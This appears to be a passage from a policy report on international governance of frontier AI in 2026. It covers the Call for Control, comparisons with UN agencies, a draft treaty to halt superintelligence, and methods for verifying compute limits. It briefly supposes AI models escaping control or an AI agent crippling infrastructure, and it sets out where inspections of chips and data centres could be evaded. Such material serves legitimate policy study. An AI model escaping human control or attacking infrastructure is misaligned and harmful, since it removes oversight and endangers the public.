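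Guterres welcomed the Call, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026). At the General Assembly, he also proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches there, up from five speeches four years earlier. These counts measure attention to AI, but many of the speakers presumably wanted different things.

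### What the Call asks for

The Call asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. This is firmer than the Paris Call, which came seven weeks later and in which developers accept outside evaluation only "where appropriate". But only a law can really make testing mandatory for a company, and signatories such as Canada, Kenya and Australia have yet to pass one.

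Governments and regional organisations are to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". The signatories could do much of this among themselves. Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, which already belong to the International Network along with the EU, could share their test results with the other signatories.

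The most ambitious request is for UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. It is also the most cautiously worded, since a government could fulfil it by commissioning a study. Støre and President Alexander Stubb were more direct in their launch statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), in which Støre said the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

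Red Lines, an appeal launched in 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Less than four weeks before that deadline, they have not done so. About 400 scientists have called for an international regulator, and OpenAI has suggested an international body.

### How would a body convene states?

The standards part of the Call's institution would be the easiest to set up, because the International Network has already published a guide to testing. The Call is vaguer about "enable verification", which could mean sending inspectors into data centres or only approving methods and laboratories for governments to use. Which governments would accept either is a separate problem.

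Its third function, convening states, is new. Before any meeting, governments would have to agree on a threshold, which they have failed to do since Seoul. Someone, most likely the developer, would have to notice that a model had reached the threshold and have a duty to tell the institution. The institution would then need enough evidence to decide whether to call a meeting.

OpenAI's Astra model shows why the wording of the trigger would matter. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. The institution would have had no grounds to act if it needed proof that a model had crossed the threshold. If it could act whenever a developer was unable to rule this out, states would have met in August, before the release in early September. Using the second rule to halt development might leave a harmless model idle for months, but using it to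 call a meeting would waste only some officials' time if the alarm were false.

Such a meeting could not stop the release, but governments could warn hospitals and power companies, ask the developer about its safeguards and press its home state to delay. Foreign governments had no such forum in June, when the US government restricted Anthropic's models.

The nearest precedent is the World Health Organization. Under its rules, a state must report a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and the director-general can then convene experts to advise on whether it is one. The WHO depends on governments to report honestly and cannot enforce its advice, and the United States left it in January 2026. With AI, a private company would usually be the first to know of a potential emergency, and the treaty would bind only the company's home state.

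### What the IPCC, ICAO and the IAEA can and can't teach

People who propose an agency for AI usually have an existing one in mind. Three of these do quite different jobs.

| Agency | Job | What gives it influence | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses published science | Governments approve its summaries line by line | The Scientific Panel, in part |
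| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets standards and audits states' oversight of aviation | Countries can refuse aircraft and airlines that fall short | None yet |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects nuclear sites and accounts for nuclear material | Its board can report a violation to the Security Council | None |

The IPCC's approval process is slow, but a government can't easily dismiss a summary it has approved. The UN's AI Panel gave up that advantage for speed, which seems right for a technology that changes monthly. The two panels differ mainly in the evidence available to them. Climate scientists work mostly with public data, while much of the best evidence on frontier AI belongs to the developers, who may keep it unpublished even after showing it to outsiders, as Anthropic did with METR. A panel that reads only published work would miss that material.

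ICAO comes closer to what middle powers need, because it mostly audits governments rather than companies. It checks whether a country's regulator can license pilots and supervise airlines. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries recognise one another's certificates if they meet the minimum standards. Other countries may therefore turn away airlines from a country that ignores the standards. An AI equivalent could check whether the United States or China properly supervises its developers, and other countries could make access to their markets depend on the result.

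That sanction works well for aircraft because they have to land, but a government can do little about copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Aviation regulators also know fairly precisely what a safe wing is, after a century of testing and crashes, whereas AI testers still disagree with their own automatic graders. Finally, ICAO audits assume that a national regulator exists. The United States, the country that matters most, has no federal body with a legal mandate to license frontier models, so auditors would have little to audit there.

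The IAEA has the strongest powers of the three, and advocates of binding limits tend to prefer it. Its inspectors can measure stocks of plutonium, which is difficult to make and fairly easy to detect, and the agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. AI has no comparable material for inspectors to measure. They could count chips, but the same chip can train a dangerous model or recommend films, and a thief can copy a finished model's weights onto a few ordinary drives.

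The IAEA comparison also has a political flaw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, accept inspections only on sites they offer voluntarily. An AI agency that copied this bargain would inspect Norway and Kenya, which have no frontier models, while leaving out the two countries that do. To be worth having, the agency would need to place the heaviest duties on the strongest states, which accepted the nuclear treaty partly because it exempted them from mandatory inspections.

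A new agency would probably borrow from all of these. Aviation-style audits and WHO-style alerts could begin with the countries that want them, and the Call's signatories could start without waiting for a charter. Inspections make sense only if the United States and China take part.

### Shanghai, the G7 and the G20

China has built a rival forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Fu told the Security Council that it now exists in Shanghai as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI, and invited more countries to join. Kazakhstan belongs to both this organisation and Pax Silica, and has also signed the Call for Control. Belonging to all three suits a country that wants good relations with everyone, but the State Department's draft letter would require it to choose.

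China's organisation may attract countries without much computing power if it brings affordable models and training. But it is a poor place to agree on a safety threshold, because the US government has strong reasons to stay out and members that depend on Chinese models may hesitate to criticise them. Nothing Fu said in September suggests that the organisation would test or inspect Chinese developers.

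The G7 has the opposite problem. Its members are rich democracies that already share the Hiroshima code, and at Évian developers offered to work with the group on standards. But China, India and poorer countries are not members. If the US president agrees, the G7 can quickly draft rules for American companies, but it then has to persuade everyone else to adopt them.

The G20 includes the United States, China and several large developing countries, plus the EU and the African Union. Krasodomski wants Britain to use its 2027 presidency for guardrails against loss of control. That presidency is the best scheduled opportunity to get the United States and China to agree to the same text. The text might contain little, however, because the G20 works by consensus and has no permanent staff. Norway, Finland, Kenya and Singapore are not members, but the host can invite guests.

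When Britain last chaired the G20, leaders at the April 2009 London summit created the Financial Stability Board in response to the financial crisis. The board monitors the financial system and coordinates standards without a treaty, and its members agree to have others review them. A similar board for AI could collect incident reports and compare national oversight. But leaders in 2009 had just watched large banks collapse, and the United States wanted the board. As chair in 2027, Britain would have to start with something the United States has already accepted in another form, perhaps incident handling, on which the United States has a deal with China, or the audits in the White House Accord.

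### Does frontier safety crowd out poorer countries?

Many governments think the discussion of loss of control leaves out their main problem, which is having too little AI. They need electricity, computing power, data in their own languages and people who can use them. South Korea's president told the General Assembly that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it. President Lula of Brazil accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel while racing without ethical limits. Fu told the Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. In March, The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, had asked governments to broaden "AI safety" to cover social, political and economic harm.

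The complaint is strongest against small forums and weaker against the UN itself. Rich countries and companies wrote most of the early safety texts, and even in the International Network's joint tests, there is no record of Kenya running a model. At the UN's meeting in Geneva, to which 163 countries sent delegations, access and capacity dominated and frontier safety seems to have come second, so which concern gets less attention depends largely on the forum.

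Supporters of frontier safety reply that poor countries have the most to lose from an accident. A ministry with three security staff will recover more slowly from an attack by an AI agent than a bank in London would, and an engineered pathogen would do the most damage where hospitals are weakest. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control, so at least two African governments see no contradiction. The Call also says that stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. It offers countries help with evaluating models but doesn't say how they would get the models or the computers to run them.

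The two aims do conflict over open-weight models. Fu and Delangue both want more openness, and a free model that runs on local machines may be the only capable one a poor country can afford. If developers could not release the weights of models above a capability threshold, poor countries would lose that option. The loss would be small at first, because models well below the frontier can translate letters and answer farmers' questions. But cheap models keep improving, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover the ones that poorer countries rely on.

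Poorer countries could therefore reasonably set conditions for supporting a threshold. They hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and a new UN institution would need those votes. In return, they could ask for seats on the body that sets the threshold, guaranteed access to models that pass, and money for their own testers. Computing power for Kenya's evaluation team, for example, would also give the International Network another institute that can run the tests itself.

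## What would a binding agreement need, and could it be checked?

The Call for Control asks UN members to explore an institution that can "enable verification", but there is still no agreement on frontier AI for it to verify. The only AI treaty written to bind states barely affects frontier development.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and the EU signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China did not take part in drafting it. The convention binds only the states that ratify it, and it can enter into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. By September 2025, none of the signatories had ratified it.

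A state that ratifies the convention must apply its principles, such as privacy and transparency, to public bodies and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, the state can either apply the same principles or address the risks in some other suitable way. Treaties of this kind bind only states, so the Council of Europe has to deal with developers separately. For example, it signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI (Council of Europe, 2026).

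The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most frontier training takes place before a system is in use. The convention has no safety threshold and no inspectors, so a state could comply fully while a company on its territory trained a model of any size.

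### A draft that would stop superintelligence

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published a much stricter text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts the articles of a treaty that would halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would sacrifice useful technology and the American lead, and that no government is ready to sign it, but it is useful here because it is specific enough to test.

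The draft limits the operations a developer may use in training.

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The state reports the run beforehand and shows the code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

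The treaty's upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Switzerland's public model Apertus, which is far from the frontier, took about six times the limit to train. The Swiss could keep using Apertus under this treaty, but they would need an exemption to train a successor of the same size. The joint models that some middle powers hope to build would also need exemptions.

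The draft would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building within 120 days.

Restricting research is the most contentious part. Training methods improve so quickly that any fixed limit on computing operations is soon outdated. Scher and colleagues calculate that the minimum size of cluster inspectors would have to monitor would fall to a third of its previous level each year, until it included home computers. They would therefore ban or supervise research on better general training methods, training spread across scattered sites, and faster AI chips. Parties could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

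An Executive Council would run the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto the technical staff. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other states would each send a representative to the division that classifies research, and the council could invite some of them to its discussions. They would have no vote on the council and would not have to contribute to the regular budget.

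This is a lot to ask of them. A university in Bengaluru that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. India has refused for decades to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it treats states unequally, and it would probably object to this agreement for the same reason.

### Must the United States and China lead?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. These estimates are rough, but they are good reason to think that both countries have to take part, and early.

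They are weaker evidence that the two should govern alone. The draft requires monitoring at the factories that make AI chips and memory, and names lithography machines as another input to watch. Much of that industry is in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Without their consent the count of new chips would fail, so they have grounds to ask for seats, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with such leverage may get them. China would not accept Taiwan as a party, so the draft suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan admits international nuclear inspectors without belonging to the nuclear treaty.

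A middle power can also start a negotiation that others must finish. Ireland proposed the 1961 UN resolution that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1997 Canada went further and hosted the signing of a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, China and Russia did not join. That treaty still did some good because many of the countries that used mines joined it. An AI treaty without the two main hosts of frontier developers would mostly restrain countries that have none.

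### Counting chips

Verification would begin with an inventory of advanced AI chips. Only a few factories make them, so inspectors could record each chip's serial number as it left the production line and track the chip to its data centre. In principle, the number of chips made, minus the number destroyed, should equal the number declared.

Most of the data needed for a chip inventory exists in 2026, in manufacturers' sales records and the US government's export licence files. But small errors matter. If factories had shipped ten million chips and states declared 9.8 million, the inventory would be 98 percent complete, and the missing 200,000 would be enough for one of the largest clusters in the world.

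The older stock is the bigger problem. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, writes that most of China's computing power comes from American chips that buyers smuggled in or use remotely. If so, China's first declaration would reveal years of smuggling unless it dishonestly left those chips out. China also makes some chips in its own factories, which outsiders know less about.

Checking a chip's location remotely is still partly a research problem. One method sends the chip a coded question from a trusted server and times the answer. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answer,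 since a state that extracted the key could answer from anywhere. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional tracking software for its customers.

### Finding and inspecting data centres

How easily a state could hide a cluster depends on the cluster's size. The times below use the draft's assumptions, under which an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. The last column gives the judgement of Scher and colleagues.

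| H100s or equivalent | Power | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Can others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 4 months | Hard |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | Yes |

Inspectors could miss medium-sized clusters of chips. A thousand chips use no more electricity than a mid-sized factory, yet they could break the draft's main limit in under two weeks. They would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the size of run that California regulates. Inspectors would therefore be much better at catching a run that large than at enforcing the draft's limit. A looser treaty would be easier to check, but it would protect less each year as training methods improved.

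Each state would submit a register of the clusters on its territory, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before any chips moved. Inspectors would compare the register with what they found. Arms control inspectors have done similar work. Under the 1991 START treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) teams made hundreds of visits to each other's missile sites in the first few years. No international body inspects data centres today, but satellite images and electricity records already reveal the largest ones.

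The draft covers suspicious undeclared sites with "challenge inspections", borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one party demand a visit to another at short notice. No party has ever requested one in the convention's more than 25 years, possibly because governments fear a political row if the inspectors find nothing.

Military data centres are the most obvious place to hide violations. The draft would give inspectors less physical access to sensitive buildings and rely more on instruments there. Neither country would sign without some such clause, but each would suspect the other of using it to cheat.

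### Checking the work without seeing the secrets

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they still need to know what the chips are doing, because the same machines can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Inspectors can get some clues from power and network meters. Training has usually required far more traffic between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also fit slow cables between chips to make large-scale training impractical.

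This test has become less reliable because reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the progress at the frontier, and from outside, a model being trained on tasks looks a lot like one in ordinary use.

Inspectors could check more directly by repeating some of the work. The operator would record the code, data and intermediate versions of a model, and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record so that any later changes could be detected. Inspectors would pick random segments of the work, run them again on a trusted machine and compare the results. If 1 percent of the segments were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time.

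Researchers have not yet made this work routinely on a frontier cluster. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so repeating a job may not give exactly the same result even if the developer was honest, and a dishonest developer might hide small changes within the permitted error. Repetition also checks only declared jobs. To catch undeclared work, inspectors must check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the chips could have done.

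The records contain a company's most valuable secrets. Chatham House thinks that China cannot accept outsiders accessing confidential model weights and training processes, and American developers would be about as reluctant. One answer is a sealed machine that both sides have examined and that reports only whether the results match. Britain and Norway worked on the same problem for nuclear warheads from 2007. They built a prototype that measured radiation from an object but showed only a yes or no. Doing the same for AI would require a computer that two rival intelligence services both trust.

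The chips could eventually do part of the checking. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing mechanisms secure enough for this would take two to five years, and a year after that estimate they knew of no significant progress. Until such mechanisms exist, inspectors would have to be on site or the owner would have to switch the chips off.

An agreement signed now would also have to control some uses of finished models, or developers could continue forbidden research with the models they already have. Scher and colleagues wrote that models from 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research very much, so inspectors could mostly ignore how people used existing models. That assumption is outdated, since by May 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Controlling use would mean looking at what customers and staff ask an AI to do, which is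 more intrusive than counting chips and easier to evade.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal violations that instruments miss. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research the proposal would restrict. Inspectors could interview them, watch for groups who stop publishing or change jobs together, and offer protection and rewards to anyone who reports a secret project.

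Some protections for whistleblowers already exist. California protects employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, and the governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels. But a Chinese engineer has no comparable protection, and an American working on a classified project could face prison for talking to a foreign inspector. A whistleblower would need somewhere safe to go, and their family might need to move too.

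A secret project could limit its risk of exposure by employing very few people. AI agents make that easier because they can do work that once needed a large team, without adding people who might reveal the project. The agents' activity logs would be excellent evidence if inspectors could obtain them.

| Method | In use in 2026 | Still in development | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales and export records | Secure location checks | Smuggled stock, output of undeclared factories |
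| Inspecting sites | Satellite images, power records | Agreed access to data centres | Clusters of about 1,000 chips or fewer, work at military sites |
| Checking computation | Power and network meters | Sealed repetition of work, secure chips | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| Asking people | Some national whistleblower laws | Protection across borders | Small teams that rely on AI agents |

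The methods are stronger together, because a state that wanted to hide a large training run would have to falsify its chip records, conceal a building and keep its staff quiet for months. All of the methods could still fail to detect a project that used a thousand chips.

### Where middle powers would be useful

American and Chinese inspectors will suspect each other of spying, so third countries could help with inspections. After the Korean War, the two sides could not agree on a single neutral inspector, so one nominated Sweden and Switzerland and the other nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. An AI agreement could use similarly mixed teams. The United States might nominate Norway or Japan, for example, and China might nominate Kazakhstan, which has joined both American-led and Chinese-led AI groups.

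Few middle powers would look neutral to both sides on their own. Norway, for example, is in NATO, and Singapore buys American chips under American rules. Middle powers would also need to train their inspectors. Britain's testers know frontier models better than most, but auditing a data centre takes different skills.

A second role is to host equipment. The sealed machine that repeats a developer's work should not be in the United States or China. Switzerland could host it, since it has the supercomputing centre that helped train Apertus and a long history of hosting negotiations between other countries. Any country with good network connections could host the servers that check where chips are.

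The nuclear test-ban treaty is an encouraging precedent. Although it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, its organisation runs monitoring stations in dozens of countries, and these stations have detected North Korea's tests. An AI monitoring network could also begin with volunteers, who would declare their computing clusters and let one another inspect them. The network would provide no information about American or Chinese data centres, but it would show which methods work and what they cost, and train people to use them.

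Suppliers could help by building the checks into their products. South Korean memory makers, for instance, could add serial numbers that are hard to forge. Doing this at the factory would be cheaper than retrofitting millions of chips later. But Nvidia designs most AI chips, and customers may avoid a chip with a built-in monitor if a rival sells one without it.

### When would restraint pay?

Even perfect inspection would not help if the US and Chinese governments preferred to race. In November 2026, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that states can limit development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

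Whether the first claim is true depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with the gain from winning. Consider an example with invented numbers. If both countries restrain themselves, each gains 5 points and there is no disaster. If one races alone, it gains 8 points and the other gains 1, with a 20 percent chance of a disaster that hurts both. If both race, each gains 4 points, and the chance of disaster rises to 30 percent. The table shows one country's expected result.

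| Cost of a disaster | Both restrain | It races alone | It restrains alone | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | −3 | −2 | Do what the other does |
| 40 | 5 | 0 | −7 | −8 | Restrain, whatever the other does |

With a cost of 10, the game is the prisoner's dilemma that people often see in the race between companies. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest that way, while a philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, rejects the comparison. With a cost of 20, it becomes an assurance game, also called a stag hunt because hunters can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt. With a cost of 40, restraint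 is the best choice even for a country that expects its rival to race.

Verification matters most in the second case. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only for a country that is confident enough that the other will restrain itself too. In the example, with a cost of 20, a country should restrain itself if it thinks there is a better than even chance that its rival will. With a cost of 16, it would need to be about 88 percent sure. A government that fears a disaster less therefore needs better inspections to justify restraint.

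### The case against

The argument fails if leaders don't believe the disaster could happen, and no experiment can settle how likely or how harmful it would be. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump said at the White House in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A leader who thinks that way is playing the first game in the table.

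The example also treats the two countries as equals. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently second, so the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions that would hold back China's progress. According to Mahmood, American hawks want to extend a lead of six to twelve months to as much as two years before negotiating. Mahmood doubts that unequal rivals will sign, because past rivals signed bilateral agreements on strategic arms only when they were roughly equal or after one side had concluded that it could not win.

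Older history offers slightly more support for an unequal agreement. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tonnes of battleship for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed. It resented the ratio and left the treaty in 1936. So a weaker power may sign an unequal deal, but the deal may not last for the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

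Contrary to the hawks, an essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both sides can then preserve the existing balance of power. This seems right about the incentives, though a close race is also when a little cheating brings the most advantage. Pressure also makes verification harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it wants to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese records will not show chips from a separate Chinese supply chain.

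The table does not include middle powers. A disaster would hurt them too, and they would gain little from either side's victory, so restraint is in their interest in all three cases. They can do little to change how much Washington or Beijing values winning, but they can make each more confident about what the other is doing, which is a good reason for them to invest in inspection.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

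The US and Chinese governments are talking, but about much smaller steps than a binding agreement. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a first dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

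When President Xi Jinping visited the White House that month, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They reached no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

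In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without them. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the official Chinese account, is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for cooperation against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

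*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They don't limit either side's AI, and nobody will enforce or verify them. Even so, Scher and colleagues would start a staged version of their own treaty with such measures.

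Other countries are not part of the channel. If an American AI agent broke into a Brazilian bank, the Chinese government might hear about it before the Brazilian government did. Governments on good terms with both the United States and China could ask for copies of any alert that concerns them. Sharing those alerts would not set either superpower back in the AI race.

### Does a real agreement have to wait for a crisis?

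Chatham House wrote in March 2026 that an enforceable agreement is close to impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, China will not open its models to inspectors, and middle powers worry about access and growth. Better summits will not change those interests, but a crisis might, because governments would have to decide quickly and would find it harder to defend a veto.

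Its examples show that shocks can produce rules, though often modest ones. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on warning one another of nuclear accidents within five months, but they did not adopt one on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks, and regulators already had a set of rules to build on. COVID-19 is a cautionary example, because countries shut borders and competed for vaccines, and adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025.

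After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year. Although the crisis had badly frightened both governments, they left underground tests out of the ban because such tests were hard to detect from abroad.

Chatham House recommends preparing treaty texts that already include red lines and are divided into sections governments can adopt separately. It says evaluation bodies should have a formal role in emergencies, and governments should decide in advance which events would trigger special powers. The paper also calls for ways to shut down or repair a model quickly, diplomatic back-channels, better information from companies, and more investment in hardware controls. It recommends that officials be ready to explain a crisis to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.

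The last item matters more than it may seem to. If an AI agent crippled a power grid and each superpower suspected the other, the crisis could speed up the race. The superpowers would first need a shared account of what had happened, and evaluation bodies in third countries might be the only sources both sides trusted.

Scher and colleagues have a more basic objection to waiting, which is that there may be no time for a treaty once a model has escaped control. They want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. A smaller accident might still serve as a warning, but no one can ensure that the first serious accident will be small.

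Waiting also uses up time needed to develop verification. Governments can redraft a treaty in weeks, but secure monitoring for chips may take two to five years to develop. If the political opening came tomorrow and lasted six months, negotiators would have to rely on paperwork, satellite images and on-site inspectors.
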